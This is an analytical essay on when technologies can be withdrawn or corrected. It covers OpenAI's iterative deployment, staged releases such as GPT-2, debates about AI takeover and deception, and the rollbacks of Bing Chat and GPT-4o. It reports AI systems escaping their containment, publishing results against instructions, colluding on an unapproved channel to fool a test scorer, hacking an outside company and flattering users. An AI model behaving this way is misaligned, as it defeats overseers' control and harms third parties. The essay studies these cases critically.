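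Regulators sometimes withdraw a product quickly. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave approval for growers to treat lettuce and tomatoes with leptophos, although there was already evidence that this pesticide damaged nerves. Workers at a Texas factory that made it developed severe nervous disorders, and after press coverage the agency soon revoked its approval. In this case the injuries were obvious and the approval was recent. But most pesticides on sale in the 1980s predated the current rules, and Morone and Woodhouse report that the EPA had enough staff to examine only a few dozen pesticide chemicals closely each year. A regulator with so little capacity for review can fail to discover that a product should be withdrawn, even if it has full legal authority to withdraw it.

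Competition makes withdrawal harder. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that companies or countries may become so convinced one technology is the future that they compete only to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. A company then fears that withdrawing its product would mean losing its place to a rival, even if it would prefer everyone to stop.

Collingridge's political answer was to share power among groups with different interests and give each a veto. This could protect people before a product is released, because those at risk could block it, but after release a group that profits from the product could veto its withdrawal. Genus and Stirling also criticise him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected, or how to ensure that weaker groups have any influence.

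One way to reduce the problem is to decide before release who must prove that a product is safe. Morone and Woodhouse treat the burden of proof as part of a cautious strategy. If an approval expires after a fixed time, the maker must show that the product is safe enough to continue, and a regulator short of evidence or political support does not have to win a dispute to stop it. Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trials in the European Union's AI Act, apply some of this caution before a product goes on sale. Eguiluz and colleagues explain that authorities can suspend or end such a trial if it reveals serious dangers to health, safety or rights. Stopping at that stage is fairly cheap because the product does not yet have a market.

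## The dispute over releasing AI systems step by step

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its approach to releasing AI as learning in small steps. Under this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases successive AI systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Collingridge's small steps were trials that few people depended on, whereas each of OpenAI's steps is usually a more capable system, which it may offer to millions of people at once. Some critics object mainly to the number of users, and others to the increase in capability.

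### Why OpenAI releases in steps

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI said it aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that what seems right in theory often works out strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far. By deploying weaker systems first, it hoped to avoid situations where people have only "one shot to get it right".

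Widespread use can reveal failures that tests miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of containing at least one such answer. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about a hundred of them, and if users report them, the developer can start looking for the cause.

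OpenAI also argued that society needs time, and that a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves and let governments write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, likewise writes that society has to understand and absorb each new level of capability, and that this cannot happen "in a vacuum". He adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

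The argument also depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's 2025 page *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before, people can learn how to make the next one safe by studying the current one. However, the page calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

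In 2023 OpenAI promised to alter its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it said it might restrict some future systems to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would give users less power in return for more resilience. OpenAI doesn't specify in these statements what evidence would justify such changes. Its criteria for deployment are in a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework.

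Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view without relying on OpenAI's plans for AGI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organisations will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has worked reliably where less is at stake. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

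Because people can seldom identify AI's risks before deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Their view is close to Wildavsky's, but they give regulators more to do. They note that Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. They also admit that nothing similar happened in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product and regulators have been slow to act.

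### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI's first staged release is now part of the dispute. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent prose and gave reasonable results in about half its attempts on familiar topics. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It released four versions in all over nine months. Because GPT-2 was an open-weight model, OpenAI could not take back a version after releasing it.

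| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) states that the intervals between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave unreleased versions to outside researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. Results like this made the company more cautious. MIT Technology Review noted that the outside researchers had quantified threats that were previously only speculative.

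Later findings made OpenAI less cautious. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers found the full model's text only slightly more convincing than text from the version already available. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

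OpenAI now thinks it was too careful with GPT-2. Altman calls the concern "a misplaced worry", though he says it led the company to discover iterative deployment. On the 2025 page, OpenAI cites GPT-2 as an example of its approach when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly, which was to practice by treating a weak system with "outsized caution".

Miles Brundage, who took part in the release decisions and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried more that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that stopping a release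 would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the reasons for caution. In the announcement, OpenAI listed ways that people might misuse this particular model, did not mention a sudden leap to AGI, and called its decision an experiment that it was not sure was right. It is harder to judge whether the worry was misplaced. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2, and by November other developers had published larger models, so anyone determined to misuse such a model did not have to wait for OpenAI. As with the rules for recombinant DNA, we cannot tell from the absence of harm whether the precaution was unnecessary or effective.

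OpenAI said the small increase in credibility scores between the last two versions of GPT-2 made it more inclined to release the full model. That was sensible for GPT-2, but a developer that compares each system only with the previous one may accept a series of small increases that add up to one it would have refused.

### How learning from mistakes can fail

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that in most technical fields it works to try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. He reasons that if this is enough to make AI safe, humanity will probably be fine, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should study the cases in which it isn't enough. This argument is about where researchers should put their effort and does not establish that such cases are likely.

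Wentworth's simplest case is a problem that people hide from themselves. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen. The programmers fix some faults and stop the software from reporting the rest, so customers still have problems that the executive no longer knows about. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. This discourages mistakes that the raters notice but can reward mistakes that look like good answers.

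People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of his examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans without asking whether others could turn it into a bomb. Testing the generator as a source of electricity would not raise that question, and by the time somebody discovered the danger, the plans would have spread widely.

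Slow feedback is another difficulty. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, arguing that a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm. This simplifies the history, since experts warned about the fuel in 1925, but short trials could not settle whether it was harmful.

His last case concerns goals that nobody can measure well. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Developers who improve whatever they can measure may therefore get a system that is better at persuading people but no better at helping them, while their figures steadily improve.

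None of these failures requires a sudden leap in capability, so OpenAI cannot rule them out just by showing that progress is gradual. They also occur outside AI, as the early history of steam boilers shows. Wentworth replies that organisations often discover hidden problems only through a disaster, and that humanity has survived this because until recently people had few ways to wipe themselves out.

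### The first critical attempt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that opposes building superintelligence, divide AI development into the time before a system could kill everyone or resist correction and the time after. They argue that developers can experiment in the first period, but what they learn must work in the second, when a serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

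The book's online supplement, which MIRI staff assembled, explains why testing weaker systems may not help. In its analogy, you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. The townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and refuse him the real job. You learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army, because he didn't have one in the town.

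In the chatbot example, enough conversations will reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000. But if the failure occurs only when the system could take over, and no trial gives it that chance, ten million conversations a day will not reveal it. Developers could try to deceive a system into believing it had the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the result would depend on an untested theory of how the AI thinks, and that the theory might not hold for a more intelligent successor. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they understand a machine thoroughly, but they don't believe anyone understands AI nearly that well.

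MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one writer's views, applies this reasoning to OpenAI's policy. It objects first to the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would expect from past data, and such a trend can be extremely fast. OpenAI's page forecasts a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. The response describes this as centuries of change within a few years, which is a slight exaggeration, because OpenAI said only that the transformation would start within a few years. The objection is still a good one, because people need enough time between systems to learn something, and continuous progress does not guarantee that they will have it.

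In the response, the MIRI writer also accuses OpenAI of using uncertainty as an excuse to continue, and compares its language with that of a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer. The writer argues that a company that thinks its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. Brundage made much the same complaint about the burden of proof, but he supported iterative deployment, whereas the MIRI writer wants companies to stop racing to build superintelligence.

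### What earlier failures can teach

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), disputes the idea of a single decisive test. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that there will be many generations of AI systems, each a little more capable and with a little more responsibility. He argues that the last could take everyone by surprise only if an earlier one developed secret goals, cared about nothing short of taking over the world, and waited for its successors to do it. He does not call this impossible, but thinks failures are much more likely to become visible and grow in size along the way.

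Collier draws a stronger conclusion in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes her as saying that if progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people must still apply lessons from safe tests to a dangerous system, however many steps lie between them. They also expect a capable system to conceal its aims until it can achieve them. Some say that companies already see failures growing and patch them without fixing the cause. Barak concedes that people might explain the failures away, in which case, he says, humanity would have had many shots and missed them all.

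Joe Carlsmith observes in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical attempt, since you could not learn from being poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at hard things the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. Whether an unrepeatable attempt is reckless therefore depends on how likely it is to fail and whether safer practice can reduce that likelihood. Carlsmith thinks the central fear about AI is that safer practice can't reduce it, perhaps because the systems would be working against the tests.

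In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) tried to estimate the odds of avoiding disaster with a hypothetical, closely guarded AI that is roughly as intelligent as a very clever person and already accepts correction in most situations. He guessed that a sudden jump in its abilities had a 25 per cent chance of causing disaster, deception 50 per cent, and confusion about what people want 70 per cent. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. Harms called this thinking aloud. If the dangers tend to occur together, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent, and any danger he left out would lower it. He regards the project as reckless and disagrees only with Wentworth's certainty that it must fail.

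Wentworth answered that training can reward a system for sounding as if it had searched its own mind for faults, but cannot show whether it did. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where a pupil who gets one equation right may be cheating, but each harder test she passes without help is some evidence that she understands. Wentworth does not trust such evidence because, in his experience, people who use something easy to observe as a guide to something hidden usually misunderstand how the two are connected.

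Harms is more convincing on whether behaviour is evidence at all, since a system that never misbehaved under very different conditions would surely be less worrying than one that often did. But the speed of progress, which the MIRI writer raised, limits how much Barak's many generations can help. Barak assumes that the length of task an AI can complete roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, if developers take six months to understand and correct a failure, the newest systems can by then do tasks twice as long as the system that failed could. If they take two years, the tasks are sixteen times as long. A lesson about how to detect deception might no longer apply after a sixteenfold change, though one about poor memory for instructions might. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases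 and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little.

### Two failures in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a problem for very long periods without help. OpenAI first allowed only limited internal use, which it monitored, and this revealed failures it could learn from. The model kept working on problems where earlier models had stopped, and it sometimes got round the restrictions meant to contain it. In one case, given conflicting instructions, it published its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to share them only inside the company.

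OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since each action can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

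This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, and that a developer can correct them fairly quickly while few people depend on the system. It is weaker evidence that the corrections will last, because OpenAI reported on its own work and tested the safeguards partly on the situations that had prompted them. Training the model to remember instructions addresses a cause, which answers one of Wentworth's complaints, but a short period without serious incidents could also mean that the remaining faults are harder to see. Withdrawal also has limits. OpenAI soon took down the public posting, but other people had already copied the idea into their own work. The idea was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but a dangerous one would have spread in the same way.

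The second case was much more serious. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with another non-profit, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that agents coordinated it on a message board OpenAI had not approved. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the discussion on the board was about how to fool the program that scored the agents' test. The attack seems to have grown out of attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

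Here the testing caused the damage. OpenAI had limited who could use the agents, but this did not limit whom the agents could affect, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor expected systems to be shown reliable in less critical settings before they were used in more critical ones. That protects the public only if testing really is less critical than deployment, and testing agents that can break out of the test environment is already a kind of deployment.

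The breach supports Barak's prediction that failures will be visible before they are catastrophic, because the agents left messages that investigators could read. But agents that tried harder to hide their plans might leave fewer messages, so the breach is weaker evidence about later, more capable systems. It also fits Wentworth's warning about poor measures, because the agents pursued a score instead of the ability that the score was supposed to measure.

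According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, OpenAI has said that agents were using unapproved message boards during training from May, about two months before the attack, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. People could have learned from the earlier behaviour without an accident, as they could have from the chemical releases that nearly caused disaster before Bhopal, if someone had recognised what it meant and acted on it.

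Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them computing credits but did not pay them. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack and excluded other questions, such as why the containment failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day but left some matters undisclosed. After the Comet crashes, public investigators had a fuselage to test and other manufacturers could learn from the results, whereas rival AI developers can learn only what OpenAI agrees to reveal about its failure.

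The two events show that people can learn under limited access, but that containment can fail while they do. OpenAI corrected the long-horizon model before the harm was serious, but in the case of the agents, the lesson came from harm to an outside company.

### How much people can learn safely

Nobody in this dispute denies that tests miss faults or that people can learn from failures. Participants disagree about whether dangerous faults will appear early, whether early failures will resemble later ones, whether people will survive the failures they need to learn from, and whether people would learn enough from a limited release. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise includes what will happen before the first superhuman system among the questions the book does not settle.

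Survival depends partly on how power is distributed. Carlsmith considers worlds in which one AI system could overpower humanity alone, in which several could do so only by working together, and in which many seize power separately, without a common plan, until people have none left. If the separate attempts are months apart, people may be able to contain each one before the next and learn by trial and error, but they have very little chance of doing so if the attempts all come within a few days. He recommends spreading power and strengthening defences so that no system could succeed alone, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

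Preventing systems from cooperating is harder. Carlsmith suggests denying them hidden ways to communicate, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated for days through a channel OpenAI had never approved. To improve resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available so that defenders can use it and no company becomes too dominant, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and preparing to change course, which is safer with hosted models than with open-weight ones.

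Developers can learn more from a limited release than OpenAI's early statements suggest. In the chatbot example, 300,000 conversations would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000. Three thousand volunteers could hold a hundred conversations each, so finding a fault that rare doesn't require millions of users. But the volunteers would have to resemble the eventual users, who would include criminals, and few criminals would volunteer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it.

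OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Nolan pointed out that the 2025 page did not mention staged deployment, in which a developer tries a model with a small group before offering it to more people. In its account of the long-horizon model, OpenAI recommends nearly the same approach, with monitoring and the power to withdraw access at each stage. It still calls the practice iterative deployment, but the lessons it describes were learned before any public release.

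Small trials are less suited to helping society adapt, because a legislature may not act on a danger that voters have never encountered. Developers could give people some warning by publishing more about what their unreleased systems can do. But people can learn about society-wide effects only through wide use, and by then users may depend on the system that needs correcting.

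## Changing a hosted chatbot after people depend on it

Microsoft and OpenAI have both had to correct chatbots that people were already using. Each company hosted its own model, so it could replace the model for every user at once. Some of the changes took effect within days and lasted. OpenAI also withdrew a popular model, restored it within days because users protested, and took another six months to retire it.

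### Two corrections within days

Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine with OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. Testers soon shared strange and hostile replies. Prakash (2023) describes one exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for testers, Microsoft linked such replies to conversations of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model. On 17 February, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*, the company limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day.

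The limits barely affected most users. Microsoft reported that the vast majority found what they wanted within five questions, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Some testers still complained, including a *New Scientist* editor who called the restricted chatbot useless, according to Futurism. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six questions per conversation and 60 a day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By June, they were 30 and 300 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

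It is hard to tell whether Microsoft gave in to complaints or relaxed a precaution as it learned more, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. Microsoft may also have been slower to act than it seems. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* cites online evidence that the company knew of problems with the chatbot in November 2022, about three months before it set the limits, although Microsoft said that its internal tests would not normally have found such long conversations.

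OpenAI acted even faster in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about their mental health. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

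OpenAI's tests before release had been misleading. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It now thinks one likely cause was the new use of people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Wentworth had described this kind of failure, in which training rewards mistakes that look like good answers. A larger trial that measured only whether users liked the model could have missed the fault too.

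OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on a New York Times report, says managers overrode an internal team's warning about sycophancy in a planned update because they prioritized usage metrics. If so, OpenAI's testers gave it too little information about the problem, and the team that did see it lacked the power to stop the update.

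Restoring the old version was easy partly because people were used to it. The flattering version had been in general use for about three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But The Decoder reports that the restored version was still sycophantic, so the quick rollback removed only the newest part of the fault and left the part that users already knew.

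### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o tended to mirror and encourage people. According to The Decoder, this helped ChatGPT gain large numbers of daily users in 2024 and 2025, but doctors also linked it to delusions in some of them. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep the trait that most needed correcting.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protest under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes people who mourned it as a friend and another who used it in a creative business and called losing it without notice a huge blow. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

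OpenAI then changed how ChatGPT handled the riskiest conversations, without removing GPT-4o again. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company said on 2 September that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It also reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed on 27 September that the system might switch models partway through an emotional conversation. Subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, but OpenAI decided when ChatGPT would use it.

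In October, Altman acknowledged that some users loved GPT-4o and that it had harmed others, and promised to keep it available to paying adults. In November, Wu records, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" on X and hoped it would die soon.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the decision and 190 days after first removing it. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety as a reason. But The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models.

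Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Victims' lawyers allege that the model put engagement ahead of safety. Consolidating the cases did not establish that ChatGPT caused the harm. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That count is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days and would probably appear in many of the cases anyway.

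The figure of 0.1 per cent understates dependence on GPT-4o, because it is a share of all users and OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o. The Decoder notes that the figure could represent hundreds of thousands of people. One of them told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist who used it feared that withdrawing it might lead to suicides. A provider has to consider the harm that withdrawing a model might do to people who rely on it for support.

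### What studies of the protest measured

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that people who come to treat a model as a companion experience later changes to it as a loss, so providers and regulators have only a limited time to alter it easily. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which users' attachment makes the technology hard to change. Naito's evidence is 150 public posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, more than 90 per cent of them from X. Of the 74 posts in Japanese, 78 per cent expressed attachment to the model, compared with 38 per cent of the 76 in English. Many of the people posting were evidently attached to GPT-4o, but two days of posts cannot show how that attachment grew or whether it led OpenAI to give up a safety measure.

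Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment, 13 per cent described dependence at work and 6 per cent did both. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to complain about users' rights (27.7 per cent against 14.9 per cent). Just over half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" made that complaint. Lai treats this as an association in a small sample of people who chose to post. If losing the choice caused some of the anger, OpenAI might have met less resistance by giving notice or keeping both models available for a while.

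OpenAI did give notice in February, and people protested even more. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the retirement. This time OpenAI did not bring the model back. It had improved the replacements, fewer people were using the model, and the lawsuits had made GPT-4o riskier to keep. Any of these might explain the different outcome.

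Wu also comes closest to measuring opposition to safety changes. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46 per cent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them, and 42 per cent wanted access to GPT-4o. About 21 per cent opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including rerouting and safety mechanisms but also any other adjustment that users thought had made the model worse.

These percentages are provisional because a language model sorted the posts and Wu has not finished checking its reliability. They are also percentages of posts rather than people, and each account wrote about ten posts on average. People who welcomed the changes had little reason to use a hashtag calling for keeping GPT-4o.

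None of the three studies measures whether attachment stopped a safety change. Showing that it did would require evidence that OpenAI planned a change for safety reasons, then dropped or postponed it because of how users felt. The reversal in August comes close, but OpenAI had presented the removal as an upgrade. Internal records might show whether this happened, and the lawsuits may make some of them public.

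### Whether the newer models were safer

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim by sending identical messages to GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (a small version of GPT-5). They scripted 14 emotional conversations of ten turns each and ran each conversation five times per model, producing 2,100 replies. An automated tool scored each reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

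| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising that someone was in danger. In a conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that it should have left to a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

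If these results hold, moving users to the newer models corrected one fault but made another somewhat worse, so people who opposed the move were not necessarily opposing safety. The results are preliminary. The first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and no clinicians checked its scores. GPT-5-mini is also not the full model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and scripted messages cannot reproduce a relationship built up over months.

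### Companion chatbots

Replika, a companion chatbot app, drew a similar reaction in 2023 when its maker removed erotic role-play. Lai cites research in which users likened the change to their companion's death. The company later restored the feature for some existing users. Naito classes the removal as a change to safety and content rules, so Replika is a closer example than GPT-4o of a safety correction that users partly reversed. But people disagree about whether erotic role-play between an adult and a chatbot is a fault, and the company may have cared more about losing customers than about their distress.

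Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18. Keeman and Keeman report that it acted after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe distress. Some teenagers had presumably become attached to their characters, but the company was still willing to end their open-ended chats. The lawsuits had made it more expensive to leave the service unchanged, and laws on companion chatbots add to the pressure to change it.

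### Which changes lasted

Microsoft and OpenAI made all five of the changes below on computers they controlled, so engineering was rarely the main obstacle.

| Change | Timing | Reason the company gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Bing Chat | 10 days after launch | Long conversations confused the model | Complaints, then looser limits within days |
| Rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update | Complete about 5 days after the release began | Sycophancy, including risks to mental health | Lasted, but the older version was also sycophantic |
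| First removal of GPT-4o | August 2025, without notice | A better model had replaced it | Reversed within days for paying users |
| Rerouting of sensitive conversations | Announced 26 days after that removal | Better handling of sensitive conversations | Protest, but Wu records no reversal |
| Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 190 days after that removal | Low use and improved replacements | Larger protest, but no reversal |

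OpenAI fully reversed only one change for paying users, and it had not justified that change on safety grounds. The case is therefore weak evidence that dependence prevents safety corrections. But a company's stated reasons may not reflect its actual motives, because a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to describe its own product as dangerous.

If OpenAI did want to remove GPT-4o for safety reasons in August, the protest delayed its removal by at most 190 days. That is much shorter than the decades it took to remove leaded petrol, though perhaps hundreds of thousands of people a day were still using the model when the delay ended. In the meantime, OpenAI reduced the danger by rerouting some conversations.

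Users can protest only against changes they notice. Naito points out that OpenAI often adjusted GPT-5 without public documentation, so outsiders could not tell which version they were using. A provider can correct faults this way with hardly any resistance, but it can also introduce them, and outsiders cannot easily check which it has done. In Collingridge's terms, such a model is highly corrigible, but society has little control over it.

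### Dependence at work

People who use a chatbot for work can find it hard to give up even if they have no affection for it. Some users in Lai's study had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out prompts that suited it and organised their work around its answers. When the model changed, they lost some of the benefit of that effort, as an experienced typist would by switching to Dvorak's keyboard.

Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, that excessive reliance on AI erodes the skills people need to work without any AI, and leaves individuals, and eventually whole countries, vulnerable if a service fails or a geopolitical conflict disrupts it. They develop the argument through scenarios.

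Hila uses game theory to explain how sensible individual choices to rely on AI could lower shared standards. Someone who finds an AI system accurate enough keeps using its work without checking it, and changes this habit only after noticing too many errors. Everyone would be better off if they all kept checking, but each person gains by not checking. Hila thinks people could avoid this result by communicating more and setting standards within institutions.

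Both works are arguments, and neither measures whether anyone has lost a skill. To test this directly, researchers could have people do the same work without AI before and after several months of using it, and compare their results with those of people who had not used it.

Even if skills do decline, some corrections can remain possible, because lost skills are mainly an obstacle to doing without AI. A lawyer who can no longer draft a contract unaided can still switch to a safer model, but would be in serious trouble if providers withdrew every model. Carefully tuned prompts and routines make even switching models harder, though most people could probably rebuild them faster than they could relearn a profession.

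Some businesses protect their routines by building on a fixed version of a model. OpenAI offers dated versions for this purpose through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies use its models in their own products. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it left the API unchanged. On 17 February it removed the API version that followed updates in ChatGPT, but Wu reports that a fixed version from November 2024 remained listed in August 2026.

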